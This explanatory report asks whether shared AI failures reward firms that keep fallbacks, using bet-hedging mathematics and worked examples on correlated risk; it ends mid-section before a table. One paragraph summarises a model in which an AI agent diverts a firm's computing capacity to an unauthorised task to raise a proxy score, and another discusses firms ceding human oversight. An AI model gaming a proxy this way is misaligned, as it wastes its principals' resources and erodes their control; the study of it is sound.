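# Do shared AI failures reward cautious firms? Aggregate risk, idiosyncratic risk and bet-hedging

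## What is the disagreement about?

Bet-hedging is a term from evolutionary biology for a strategy that gives up some average success in exchange for less variation in success from one generation to the next. A plant does this when it keeps part of its seed dormant in case the coming year is bad. In late 2026 economists published models that apply the same mathematics to AI systems. A firm that hands a function to AI can keep a fallback, meaning whatever it can still use when its main AI system fails, such as trained staff who check the output, a contract with a second supplier, or an older procedure. A fallback costs money every year and may earn nothing until something fails. In this report, a cautious firm is one that pays for a fallback, and a delegating firm is one that has handed a function to AI and kept no working alternative. The mathematics bears on whether a cautious firm ever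 recovers that expense in the market, and whether it does so when the AI systems of many firms fail at the same time.

Competition favours firms that delegate to AI, but failures punish those that delegate too much. If rivals use the same AI, however, they fail together, and none loses ground to the others. Yet bet-hedging theory implies that shared shocks, rather than idiosyncratic ones, select for hedging. The argument has no single author and draws on work in AI safety, economics, computer science and population biology.

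### Competition and oversight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI. They write that decision-makers at all levels, including governments and cultural producers as well as companies, will soon face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Their claim about companies alone is softer: a firm that maintains strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage against firms willing to cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, so human checks would slow decisions and make them worse, as well as adding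 to the wage bill. They base this argument on incentives rather than on a record of firms that kept oversight and lost.

Kulveit and colleagues add that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in human skill at it, even before the takeover happens. A firm that wants trained staff as a fallback may then struggle to find them.

Formal models lend the competitive claim some support. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm saves money by automating, but automation erodes the consumer demand all firms depend on, so competing firms automate more than is good for their joint profits. The paper also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that, as AI grows more reliable, giving people an incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares three strategies for individuals: using no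 AI, using it to complement their own work, and using it as a substitute for that work. It uses replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a strategy spreads when its payoff exceeds the population's average. Both uses of AI beat using none, but a population of people who use AI as a complement cannot keep out those who use it as a substitute.

### Failure as a corrective

The natural reply is that AI goes wrong, and that the firms that rely on it most will suffer most. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, takes this view. It expects firms to be constantly tempted to let AI complete large tasks from end to end, but it treats the resulting risks as "a natural check against ceding too much control". It expects market forces to provide most of this check, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

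The essay's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for conservative deployment, led on safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was heading for closure when the essay appeared. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The essay treats the link between safety and success as causal. This is plausible, but the sample is four companies, including Tesla, whose case was still open, and part of the punishment came from a regulator with the power to revoke licences. Cruise's failure was also confined to Cruise, since Waymo's cars stayed on the road.

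The corrective works only if the firm that fails also bears the cost. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists American industries where for a long time this did not happen, including meatpacking, steamboats and mining. It concedes that social media still has the problem, because harms there are so hard to trace to one product, and that a firm might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm's spending on verification falls towards the minimum feasible level as its liability for the cost of unverified failures approaches zero.

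### Failing together

Cruise's failure is an example of idiosyncratic risk, which strikes each firm independently of the others. Aggregate risk strikes everyone of a given type at the same time. A kitchen fire closes one restaurant in a street, whereas a power cut closes every restaurant that cooks on electricity. (Economists often write "systematic" for aggregate.)

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several systems or firms fail at once. Lo and Zhao (2026) describe the AI version in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The running copies of a model family share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and they often share data and infrastructure. A fault in any of these can affect every copy, including copies used by otherwise unconnected firms.

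Computer scientists study a related problem, algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone in a domain makes decisions with the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces its formal study to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still reduce social welfare, because the users' errors coincide. The name comes from farming, where planting a single species raises the risk of total crop failure.

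Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against relying on that analogy. They look mostly at hiring and conclude that monoculture does less harm than its critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, they argue, a shared algorithm leaves as many applicants without a job as a variety of algorithms would. But they study the people whom algorithms judge, and a fixed number of jobs doesn't help a firm whose own AI has stopped working.

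A firm that chooses a different vendor from its neighbour may still share its neighbour's failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate the diversity of a set of models. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that several layers of safeguards on AI help only to the extent that they do not all fail under the same conditions.

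Sceptics argue that markets select on relative performance. If every translation agency loses half its output in the same week, market shares can stay unchanged, in which case even the agency that delegated most recklessly has lost nothing to its rivals.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models a parallel problem. An AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Diverting capacity makes a loss common to all firms more likely. That loss would cut business income but not the agent's score, so as it becomes more likely, useful work becomes relatively less attractive to the agent, which then diverts more capacity. Prices push the other way, since diversion makes the remaining useful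 work more valuable. When Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers implied fairly low diversion and little amplification from the common risk. In this model, prices lose some of their influence over AI agents. That result does not automatically apply to selection among firms, which is a different mechanism.

### The case from bet-hedging

Population biologists come to a different view of shared shocks, and it starts from the fact that reproduction multiplies. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares two individuals over two generations. One has three offspring, each of which has one, which makes 3 × 1 = 3 grandchildren. The other has two offspring, each of which has two, which makes 2 × 2 = 4. The arithmetic mean, the sum divided by the number of periods, is 2 in both cases. The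 geometric mean is the constant factor that would give the same final product. For the steady line it is 2, and for the uneven line it is √3, or about 1.73. A handy approximation is

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/2μ,

where μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² the variance. For the uneven line this gives 2 − 1/4 = 1.75, close to the true figure.

The capital of a firm that reinvests its earnings compounds in the same way. Suppose a delegating firm triples its capital in a good year and neither gains nor loses in a bad one. A cautious firm would double its capital in either year, but the cost of its fallback reduces that factor to 1.9. The cautious firm has the lower arithmetic mean, 1.9 against 2, but after one good and one bad year it has 3.61 times its starting capital, while the delegating firm has 3 times. The cautious firm would stay ahead as long as paying for the fallback reduced its yearly factor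 of 2 by less than about 13 per cent.

Biologists call this trade bet-hedging. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, reserve the term for strategies that raise a genotype's geometric mean success while lowering its arithmetic mean. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, define a bet-hedger as a strategy that does worse on average than its rival but wins because its results vary less. Haaland and colleagues distinguish conservative from diversifying bet-hedging. In the conservative form, every individual copes moderately well in a range of conditions, much like a firm that keeps staff able to take over. In the diversifying form, members of the same type differ from one another, so one bad season does not hurt them all. A rough equivalent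 would be firms that follow the same practice but depend on different suppliers.

Whether a type (all the organisms with one heritable strategy, or all the firms with one practice) needs to hedge depends on whether its members' bad years coincide. Brennan and Lo (2012) show in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* that under idiosyncratic risk every member can do what is individually best, because in a large population they are very unlikely to all do badly at once. Under aggregate risk, when bad years coincide, uniform behaviour can wipe out the type in one generation. This matters even if the members have no common plan. In the model that Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) present in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, individuals with highly correlated risks appear to form groups even though each acts independently.

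In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the idea to copies of an AI agent. In 80 per cent of generations the environment rewards copies that complete a task, and in the other 20 per cent it rewards copies that obey a rule of conduct. All copies in a generation face the same state, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a population of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent obey the rule, even though an individual copy that chooses with these probabilities succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. The exact split depends on the rewards being all-or-nothing.

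Lo and Zhao come closest to making the full argument. In their model, some copies of an AI use part of their resources to provide a service to humans, which slows their own replication. After a failure that hits every copy, humans preferentially restore the ones that helped them, so helping works as insurance against shared failures. If a shared failure occurs in 2 per cent of training-and-deployment cycles and the service takes 10 per cent of a copy's resources, selection favours a population in which 20 per cent of copies help. This result assumes that humans restore only the helpful copies, that copies cannot restore themselves, and that humans give no other reward. If humans restore all copies alike, the helpful ones lose their advantage.

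Neither model contains a firm that decides how many people to keep on oversight. Applying the result to firms requires assuming that, after a shared failure, customers and capital move towards the firms that kept working.

### What selection means for firms

Firms do not have offspring, so a practice has to become more common among them in one of three other ways. Firms that follow the practice may grow faster, by reinvesting profits or by winning customers. Firms that do not follow it may exit through bankruptcy, closure or sale, as happened with Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Managers at other firms may also copy the practice.

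A shared failure can affect growth, exit and copying differently. Growth accumulates over good and bad years, but one bad year can force a firm to exit however good its average was. Copying depends on what outsiders can see, and during a long period without such failures they see that delegating firms have lower costs.

### Two different correlations

The sceptic who says nobody loses ground and the biologist who says shared shocks favour hedging can both be right, because they are talking about different correlations. In Frank's notation, the within-type correlations, ρ1 and ρ2, measure how far members of the same type do well or badly together, and the between-type correlation, ρ12, measures this for members of different types.

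In the street of restaurants, a power cut closes every kitchen that runs on electricity, so the correlation within that type is very high. A restaurant that kept a gas stove can still cook, and may fill all its tables that evening. The correlation between the two types is then low, and the biological argument applies. But if the cut also darkens the street and customers stay at home, the gas stove brings in nothing extra. Both correlations are then high, and the sceptic is right.

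## Why does a shock shared by a whole type select more strongly for hedging?

Suppose 1,000 firms follow each of the two practices in the earlier example, and every firm starts with one unit of capital. A delegating firm is equally likely to have a good year, in which it triples its capital, or a bad year, in which it keeps it unchanged. A cautious firm multiplies its capital by 1.9 every year. If each delegating firm's good and bad years are independent of the others', then after two years about 250 of them hold nine units, 500 hold three and 250 still hold one. Together they have about 4,000 units, against 3,610 for the cautious firms. If instead all the delegating firms have their good and bad years at the same time, then after one of each, every delegating firm holds three units, and their total of 3,000 is less than the cautious firms' 3,610.

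A single delegating firm faces the same odds whether the risk is idiosyncratic or aggregate. When the risk is idiosyncratic, one firm's good year offsets another's bad year, so the total capital of delegating firms grows at the arithmetic mean rate, even though three quarters of them end up poorer than a cautious firm. When the risk is aggregate, only a later good year can offset a bad one. The average over all possible two-year histories is still 4,000 units, but more than half of that comes from the one history in four with two good years. Over a long period, capital falls below the average in almost every history.

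### From yearly factors to a growth rate

Write R₁ for a type's average success in year 1, R₂ for year 2 and so on. In biology this is the number of offspring per member, and for firms it is the growth factor of all the capital that firms of one type hold. A type of initial size N₀ then has, after T years, the size

N(T) = N₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_T.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that

ln(N(T)/N₀) / T = (ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln R_T) / T.

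If the years are independent draws from one distribution, the right-hand side approaches the average of ln R. This is the long-run growth rate, and the type with the highest rate eventually makes up almost the whole population. Robson and Samuelson (2019) argue in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that this result holds even though no population grows forever, as long as the types keep the same ranking when the population nears its limit.

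The long-run growth rate is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so the earlier approximation carries over. If R has a mean μ near 1 and a modest variance V, types rank by roughly

μ − V/2.

### How far members' fortunes go together

V is the variance of the whole type's average, which can be far smaller than the variance that any one member faces. Frank and the population geneticist Montgomery Slatkin separated the two in 1990. Suppose a type has n members, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

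V = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

In a large type the first term vanishes and V = ρσ². Frank treats 1/ρ as an effective sample size. With a within-type correlation of 0.1, the average of a million members fluctuates as much as the average of ten independent individuals, and adding more members barely steadies it.

Substituting this into the growth formula ranks large types by μ − ρσ²/2. The ranking depends on the arithmetic mean when ρ = 0, because the variance drops out, and on the geometric mean when ρ = 1, because the whole individual variance counts. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, credit this contrast to a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Cohen.

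The formula also gives the most that hedging can cost before cautious firms, as a group, fall behind. Suppose a delegating firm's yearly growth factor has a mean near 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and that a fallback would remove all of this variation. If delegating firms' fortunes are perfectly correlated, the fallback can cost up to 0.3²/2, or 4.5 per cent of capital a year. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is 0.45 per cent, and at zero correlation any cost would leave cautious firms behind. The risk to each firm is the same in all three cases, so only the correlation changes how strongly selection favours the fallback.

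A small example shows how little idiosyncratic risk contributes. In *Bet-hedging*, Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) imagine a mother with two eggs and nests that each flood independently with probability one half. If she puts both eggs in one nest, either both offspring survive or neither does. If she uses two nests, she has no survivors with probability one quarter, one with probability one half, and two with probability one quarter. Both choices average one survivor, but using two nests cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5.

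When outcomes are independent, the benefit of spreading risk over two nests almost disappears in a large population, because so many one-nest mothers are trying each year that their failures and successes cancel anyway. In a population of N, the type with the higher value of μ − σ²/N has the advantage, so the second nest is worth 0.5/N of an offspring. In a population of 1,000 this is 0.0005, and a mother who loses more than that by building the extra nest does worse than one who builds only one. In a population of ten the second nest would be worth 0.05, so independent losses still matter a little in an industry with only a handful of firms.

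Suppose instead that one river floods every low-lying nest at once. The one-nest type now dies out in the first flood, and so does the two-nest type if both nests are on low ground. A hedge against aggregate risk has to leave some members, or some part of each member's success, unaffected by the shared event.

### Wet years and dry years

Starrfelt and Kokko work through a fuller example from Seger and Brockmann's 1987 account of bet-hedging. An annual plant lives where each year is equally likely to be dry or wet, and every plant in the population gets the same weather. Two types specialise, one in dry years and one in wet years. A third, the generalist, does moderately well in both. The fourth, the diversifier, produces dry-year specialists with probability 0.44 and wet-year specialists otherwise. A value of 1 in the table could stand for 100 seeds. The last two rows follow from the paper's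 formulas.

| | Dry-year specialist | Wet-year specialist | Generalist | Diversifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a dry year | 1 | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| Success in a wet year | 0.58 | 1 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Geometric mean | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| Variance for one plant, σ² | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Within-type correlation, ρ | 1 | 1 | no variation | about 0.01 |

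The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean success, but both hedgers outgrow it. If all three lines start at the same size, then after a century with fifty dry and fifty wet years the generalist line is about 3.8 times as large as the specialist line, and the diversifier line is about 14 times as large. These differences come from gaps of only one to three per cent in geometric mean yearly success.

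If rain instead falls in patches, so that every year half the plants of each type are on dry ground and half on wet, each plant's chances stay the same. But each type now achieves its arithmetic mean fitness every year, so the wet-year specialist does best and the generalist does worst. Starrfelt and Kokko call the patchy environment fine-grained and the uniform one coarse-grained, and conclude that coarse grain selects for bet-hedging far more strongly.

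The two hedgers achieve a similar result in different ways. The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger and lowers σ², the variation that each plant faces. The diversifier leaves each plant about as exposed as a specialist, and slightly more exposed than the wet-year specialist it displaces, but it lowers ρ. The success of two diversifier plants picked at random is almost uncorrelated, because one may suit the year and the other not. Since σ² and ρ multiply, Starrfelt and Kokko treat conservative and diversified hedging as the ends of a continuum, and a type can lower both quantities at once.

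The diversifier's lead over the generalist is less secure than its lead over the specialists. In this example, a generalist that yielded 0.796 instead of 0.785 would outperform the diversifier and still have a lower arithmetic mean than the wet-year specialist. This would be an exception to Haaland and colleagues' observation that the generalist never outperforms the diversifier in models of this sort, with two discrete environments. Which form of hedging does better depends on how much yield the generalist gives up to handle both environments.

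Some protection is justified without bet-hedging. Haaland and colleagues call a precaution insurance if it raises the arithmetic mean, as when a small bird stores more fat because winter temperatures vary more. The extra weight makes the bird easier for predators to catch, but starvation is worse, so storing more fat is better on average. Similarly, a firm's fallback that costs 2 a year and saves 30 once a decade saves an average of 3 a year, so it is worth having whether or not other firms fail at the same time. If it saves only 15 once a decade, the average is 1.5 a year, and only the growth argument, which depends on the correlation among delegating firms, can justify it.

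There is a complication in how fast a hedger spreads. A type's share of the population depends on its success relative to the average, and a common type pulls the average along with it. When nearly everyone has a good year, nearly everyone's share stays put. Frank shows that, if the two types' fortunes are unrelated, type 1 gains share on average when

μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂²,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two types' shares of the population. The penalty for variation thus grows with a type's own share. For a very common type it is twice the long-run discount of ρσ²/2, and for a very rare one it is close to zero. A few steady cautious firms among many volatile delegating ones would be in a favourable position by this measure.

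However, gaining share on average does not guarantee that a type will last. When the two specialists in the rainfall example compete, the dry-year type gains share on average while it makes up less than 44 per cent of the population and loses share above that. In a model of this kind, this does not lead to stable coexistence. The shares fluctuate at random until one type has almost disappeared, and in a very large, well-mixed population the type with the higher geometric mean remains.

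### A choice between two and one-or-five

The economist Arthur Robson brought aggregate risk into the theory of preferences in 1996. He asked what attitude to risk natural selection would produce if people chose among lotteries whose prizes were offspring. Heller and Nehama illustrate his result with a safe option that gives every individual two offspring and a risky option that gives everyone who picks it in a generation the same number, either one or five, with equal chance.

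If a share α of the population takes the risk, average offspring are 2 + 3α in a good generation and 2 − α in a bad one, and the long-run growth factor is the square root of their product. It peaks where 3/(2 + 3α) = 1/(2 − α), which gives α = 2/3. At that share, average offspring are 4 in a good generation and 4/3 in a bad one.

| Choice | Good generation | Bad generation | Long-run factor per generation | Descendants of one individual after five good and five bad generations |
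|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 |
| All risky, aggregate risk | 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 3,125 |
| Two thirds risky, aggregate risk | 4 | 4/3 | 2.31 | about 4,315 |
| All risky, idiosyncratic risk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 59,049 |

The bottom row shows a large population in which half of the gamblers win in every generation. Each person faces the same lottery, but making the outcomes independent raises growth from 2.24 to 3. Hedging recovers only a small part of that difference.

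In the mixed population, an individual that plays safe has two offspring, while one that takes the risk has five in a good generation and one in a bad one. Always taking the risk would produce more offspring on average, but the two choices do equally well relative to the population average, which is 4 in a good generation and 4/3 in a bad one. Two offspring are half the average in a good generation and 1.5 times the average in a bad one, so the safe choice has a mean relative success of 1. The risky choice has the same mean, from 1.25 times the average in a good generation and 0.75 times in a bad one. Two offspring matter most when others have few, much as a firm that can still deliver is most valuable when its competitors can't.

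Aggregate risk favours hedging only when the safe option's return lies between two values. Heller and Nehama prove that everyone should take the risk if the safe option yields no more than the harmonic mean of the risky option's returns, which here is 2/(1/1 + 1/5), or about 1.67. Everyone should play safe only if the safe option yields at least the arithmetic mean, 3. Between these values, a mix of the two options is best. The mix can arise because each individual chooses at random with the right probabilities, or because individuals differ in how much they dislike risk.

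Either way, every generation must split two to one in favour of the risk, including the offspring of those who played safe. If offspring all copied their parents, there would be two separate types, one always safe with a factor of 2 and one always risky with a factor of 2.24, and the risky type would take over even though shocks were perfectly shared. This limits what the example can show about firms. A cautious firm that stays cautious, and never pools its capital with that of delegating firms, can outgrow them only if its own geometric mean is higher. The diversifier's advantage would go to an owner who holds both kinds of firm and rebalances between them.

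### When the extra penalty disappears

In all these examples, reproduction happens in steps, and everyone's luck lasts exactly one step. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, treat time as continuous and separate two kinds of aggregate risk: environmental variation, which changes birth and death rates, and natural disasters, which instantly shrink the population. In their model, environmental variation affects selection exactly as idiosyncratic risk does, and selection favors extra caution only against disasters. Robatto told an interviewer, in Becker's *How We Face Risk* (2017), that earlier work had covered only disasters. He gave earthquakes and floods as examples of disasters, and changes in the supply of food and water as examples of environmental variation.

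The result on birth rates appears to contradict Robson's. If a population grows at rate r₁ in one state of the environment and r₂ in the other, and spends half its time in each, its size after time T is N₀ × exp((r₁ + r₂)T/2). Its long-run growth rate is therefore the average of r₁ and r₂, with no reduction for variation.

Robson and Samuelson explain that the two results compare the same gamble with different benchmarks. A growth factor of 5 per generation is a continuous rate of ln 5, or 1.61, and a factor of 1 is a rate of 0. The average rate is 0.80, which corresponds to a factor of √5, or 2.24. The population grows at this average rate, so it loses nothing by that benchmark, but its growth factor of 2.24 is well below the average factor of 3.

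The right benchmark depends on what idiosyncratic risk would have produced, which in turn depends on whether luck passes from parent to offspring. In the continuous model, each newborn draws its own birth rate, so a lucky parent's advantage does not compound through its family. Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, add a third case, heritable risk, in which a newborn starts with its parent's birth rate and the two share that rate until one of them draws again. Luck is still independent across families.

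In the paper's numerical example, the birth rate is 5 per cent a year with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. The population grows at 0.5 per cent a year under aggregate risk, and at the same rate under idiosyncratic risk that offspring do not inherit. If offspring do inherit it, the population grows faster, because lucky families make up an increasing share of it. By the paper's formula, growth is about 0.64 per cent a year if individuals draw a new rate every five years on average, and about 4.1 per cent if they do so once a century. The paper argues that correlation between parent and offspring helps growth, while correlation within a generation harms it.

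Firms resemble the heritable case more than the others. A firm's reinvested profit stays in the firm and shares its fortunes, which is why the 250 luckiest delegating firms in the opening example held more than half of the delegating capital after two years. For firms, then, aggregate risk can be worse than idiosyncratic risk even in continuous time. But the advantage of idiosyncratic risk depends on having many separate lines. Heller and Robson also consider dynasties whose members all draw new rates together, and find that this makes no difference in an infinite population but can change growth in a finite one. A large firm is such a dynasty, because all of its capital gets the same draw. Once a few lucky firms hold most of a type's capital, their luck no longer averages out, and the type becomes volatile even though no common cause links its members.

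### Sudden losses

Disasters keep their extra penalty because the logarithm of a type's size falls more than proportionally when a large share dies at once. Suppose that once a century, on average, something kills a share d of a type. If the deaths were spread independently over time and individuals, they would reduce the yearly growth rate by d/100. If they all come at once, the type shrinks to 1 − d of its size, which reduces the average yearly growth rate by −ln(1 − d)/100, a larger amount.

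| Share lost in the disaster | Yearly cost if losses are independent | Yearly cost if losses come together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.69% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.90% | 2.30% | 2.6 |
| 97% | 0.97% | 3.51% | 3.6 |

The last row matches Robson and Robalino's (2025) calculation, in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, of how often catastrophes would have had to strike early humans to keep their numbers roughly constant. An event that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and leaves 3 per cent of the population alive adds at most one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but takes about 3.5 percentage points off the population's growth rate.

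Mild shared losses therefore slow a type's growth hardly more than independent ones do, and the difference becomes large only when a disaster destroys most of the type. As the shared loss approaches 100 per cent, the logarithm falls without limit, and no growth in ordinary years can compensate for a total loss. For firms, the table gives the most that a fallback can cost before the cautious practice falls behind, assuming the fallback prevents the loss completely. If a failure destroys 10 per cent of delegating firms' capital once a century, a fallback that costs 0.2 per cent of capital a year is too expensive, whether or not the firms fail together. If the failure destroys 97 per cent, a fallback that costs 2 per cent a year is worth paying for only if the firms fail together.

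### Delays and ages

Robatto and Szentes's neutral result for environmental variation assumes that age does not affect births or deaths. Robson and Samuelson add age differences and consider a population that rarely switches between favourable and unfavourable conditions. If individuals cannot reproduce until they reach some age, aggregate swings in the birth rate slow growth again. Fast growth fills the population with juveniles too young to breed, so a rise in the birth rate adds less growth than an equal fall removes.

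They measure the penalty with a coefficient that is 0 when swings in the birth rate do no harm and 1 when they do as much harm as in Robson's original model. With reproduction from age 15 and a birth rate of 0.1 daughters a year, roughly as in poorer modern societies, the coefficient is 0.66. If everyone reproduced at a single age, it would be 1.

Other shared shocks carry no penalty, or even help. A change in the death rate that is the same at every age is neutral. Small, rare swings in fertility at a single age raise growth if that age is low and reduce it if that age is high. With constant birth and death rates, the dividing line is the average age of the population. This is because fast growth makes a population younger, so a boost to the fertility of the young reaches more individuals just when it occurs. Small, rare swings in the death rate at one age also raise growth. But when Robson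 and Samuelson instead vary the probability of surviving to the second age in a two-age example, the swings reduce growth.

The effect of an AI failure depends on how the damage arrives as well as how many firms it reaches. An outage or a corrupted update that wipes out much of a firm's capital and customer base within days is close to a disaster, and the extra penalty for firms losing together rises steeply with the share lost. A shared model that serves all its users somewhat worse for two years is closer to a change in growth rates. Delegating firms lose growth, but there may be little extra penalty for losing it together. Some of that penalty returns because firms need time to turn new investment into earnings, as juveniles need time to mature.

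## When does a shared failure do nothing for cautious firms?

When a failure hits every delegating firm at once, cautious firms gain ground only if they lose a smaller share of their capital than delegating firms do. The required difference depends on how much more delegating firms have grown than cautious ones since the last failure.

Suppose delegating firms grow by 10 per cent a year and cautious firms by 8 per cent, because the fallback costs them the difference. Each year, with probability p, a common-mode failure destroys a fraction L of every delegating firm's capital and a fraction L′ of every cautious firm's. The long-run growth rates are then

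delegating firms: ln 1.10 + p ln(1 − L)

cautious firms: ln 1.08 + p ln(1 − L′).

If p is 5 per cent, a failure comes once in 20 years on average. Over 20 years without one, a unit of capital grows to 6.73 units in a delegating firm and 4.66 in a cautious firm, so the delegating firm ends up 1.44 times as large. Cautious firms win in the long run if each failure more than cancels that lead. To do so, a failure must destroy more than about 31 per cent of delegating firms' capital if cautious firms lose nothing, and more than about 45 per cent if cautious firms lose 20 per cent. If both kinds of firm lose the same fraction, even 95 per cent, market shares change exactly as they would in a calm year, so cautious firms never win.

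When failures are rarer, delegating firms have more time to build a lead. At p = 1 per cent, the lead grows for a century on average and reaches a factor of 6.3. Even if cautious firms lose nothing, the failure then has to destroy more than about 84 per cent of delegating firms' capital to put cautious firms ahead.

The general condition for caution to win is

(1 − L)/(1 − L′) < (1.08/1.10)^(1/p).

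The left-hand side compares the share of capital each type keeps, so a poor fallback can be good enough when delegating firms lose nearly everything. At p = 1 per cent, if delegating firms lose 97 per cent of their capital, cautious firms win in the long run even if they lose 80 per cent of theirs. At p = 5 per cent, if delegating firms lose half, cautious firms win only if they lose no more than about 28 per cent. In practice, the cautious firms' loss, L′, depends on what the fallback has in common with the AI system it replaces and on whether customers keep buying.

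Winning here means ending up with almost all the capital after many failures. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, prove that the long-run growth rate also determines which of two investors with fixed strategies ends up with almost all of their joint wealth. This rate is a weaker guide over a limited period. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated shrinking populations that all had a geometric mean of 0.95 and found that those with more variable growth survived 100 generations more often. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) cites earlier work in which the mean growth rate alone poorly predicted how soon a population dies out or whether a competitor can invade it.

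### The expected change in share

The disagreement between the sceptic and the biologist becomes clearer in an equation for one year's change in market share. Let delegating firms be type 1, with a share q₁ of all capital, and cautious firms type 2, with the remaining share q₂. If their growth factors this year are R₁ and R₂, all capital together grows by the average R̄ = q₁R₁ + q₂R₂, and the delegating share changes by

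Δq₁ = q₁q₂(R₁ − R₂)/R̄.

Variation matters because of the division by R̄. The same gap between R₁ and R₂ moves market share more in a bad year, when the average is low, than in a good one. Starrfelt and Kokko expand the fraction for small fluctuations around an average near 1, following Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*. The expected change is then approximately

E[Δq₁] ≈ q₁q₂{(μ₁ − μ₂) + q₂ρ₂σ₂² − q₁ρ₁σ₁² + (q₁ − q₂)ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂}.

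The factor q₁q₂ scales the rate of change. It is largest, at one quarter, when the types are equally common and approaches zero when either is rare. The difference μ₁ − μ₂ is the gap in arithmetic mean growth, which favours delegating firms if failures are rare or mild enough.

The terms q₁ρ₁σ₁² and q₂ρ₂σ₂² are the two types' penalties for variation, as in Frank's condition for gaining share. The cautious firms' penalty has a plus sign because it helps delegating firms. If the fallback removes all of the cautious firms' variation, their penalty is zero.

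The last term contains the between-type correlation. A positive correlation helps whichever type is more common. In a market where most firms delegate, it weakens selection against delegating firms by offsetting part of their penalty. It has no effect when the two types have equal shares.

Now let the failure hit both types identically, so that all three correlations equal ρ and both standard deviations equal σ. The last three terms add up to

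ρσ²(q₂ − q₁ + q₁ − q₂) = 0.

When a shared failure takes the same fraction from every firm, only μ₁ − μ₂ is left in the approximation, and the type with the lower running costs gains share. The loss has no effect in the exact formula either, because it multiplies R₁, R₂ and R̄ by the same number, which cancels out.

Lande (2007) expresses the same idea more compactly in *Expected Relative Fitness and the Adaptive Topography of Fluctuating Selection*. A type's expected relative fitness is its growth rate in the average environment minus the covariance between its growth rate and the population's. In a market, a practice therefore has lower expected relative fitness the more it rises and falls with everyone else. If every practice rises and falls equally, the covariance reduces each one's fitness by the same amount, and none gains an advantage.

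However, ρ₁₂ alone is not enough to judge the sceptic's case, because a correlation measures whether two things move together but not how far each one moves. In the example above, one event causes all the variation, so ρ₁₂ is 1 even if a failure costs delegating firms 60 per cent of their capital and cautious firms only 1 per cent. The covariance, ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂, is then small because σ₂ is small, and cautious firms win comfortably at p = 5 per cent.

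Cautious firms also lose in the long run if they fail as often and as badly as delegating firms but independently of them. The correlation between the two types is then zero, but cautious firms bear the same losses and grow more slowly between failures. This correlation doesn't affect long-run growth rates, but it does affect how smoothly shares change along the way. If both types lose 40 per cent in the same year, shares hardly move, but if only delegating firms fail that year, their share drops from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent and recovers when cautious firms fail.

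The sceptic is therefore right when cautious firms lose almost as much as delegating firms (L′ is close to L). The biologist's argument holds only if the failure spares cautious firms most of the damage or lets them profit. If they win enough customers during the failure to add 10 per cent to their capital, then at p = 5 per cent caution wins once delegating firms lose about 24 per cent, down from 31 per cent.

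### When does it matter that failures are shared?

Cautious firms could also win if delegating firms failed independently. With many delegating firms, a fraction p of them fails each year, and as a group they grow by a factor of 1.10(1 − pL). If cautious firms lose nothing, they win when this factor is below 1.08. The table gives the share of capital that a failing delegating firm must lose for cautious firms to win.

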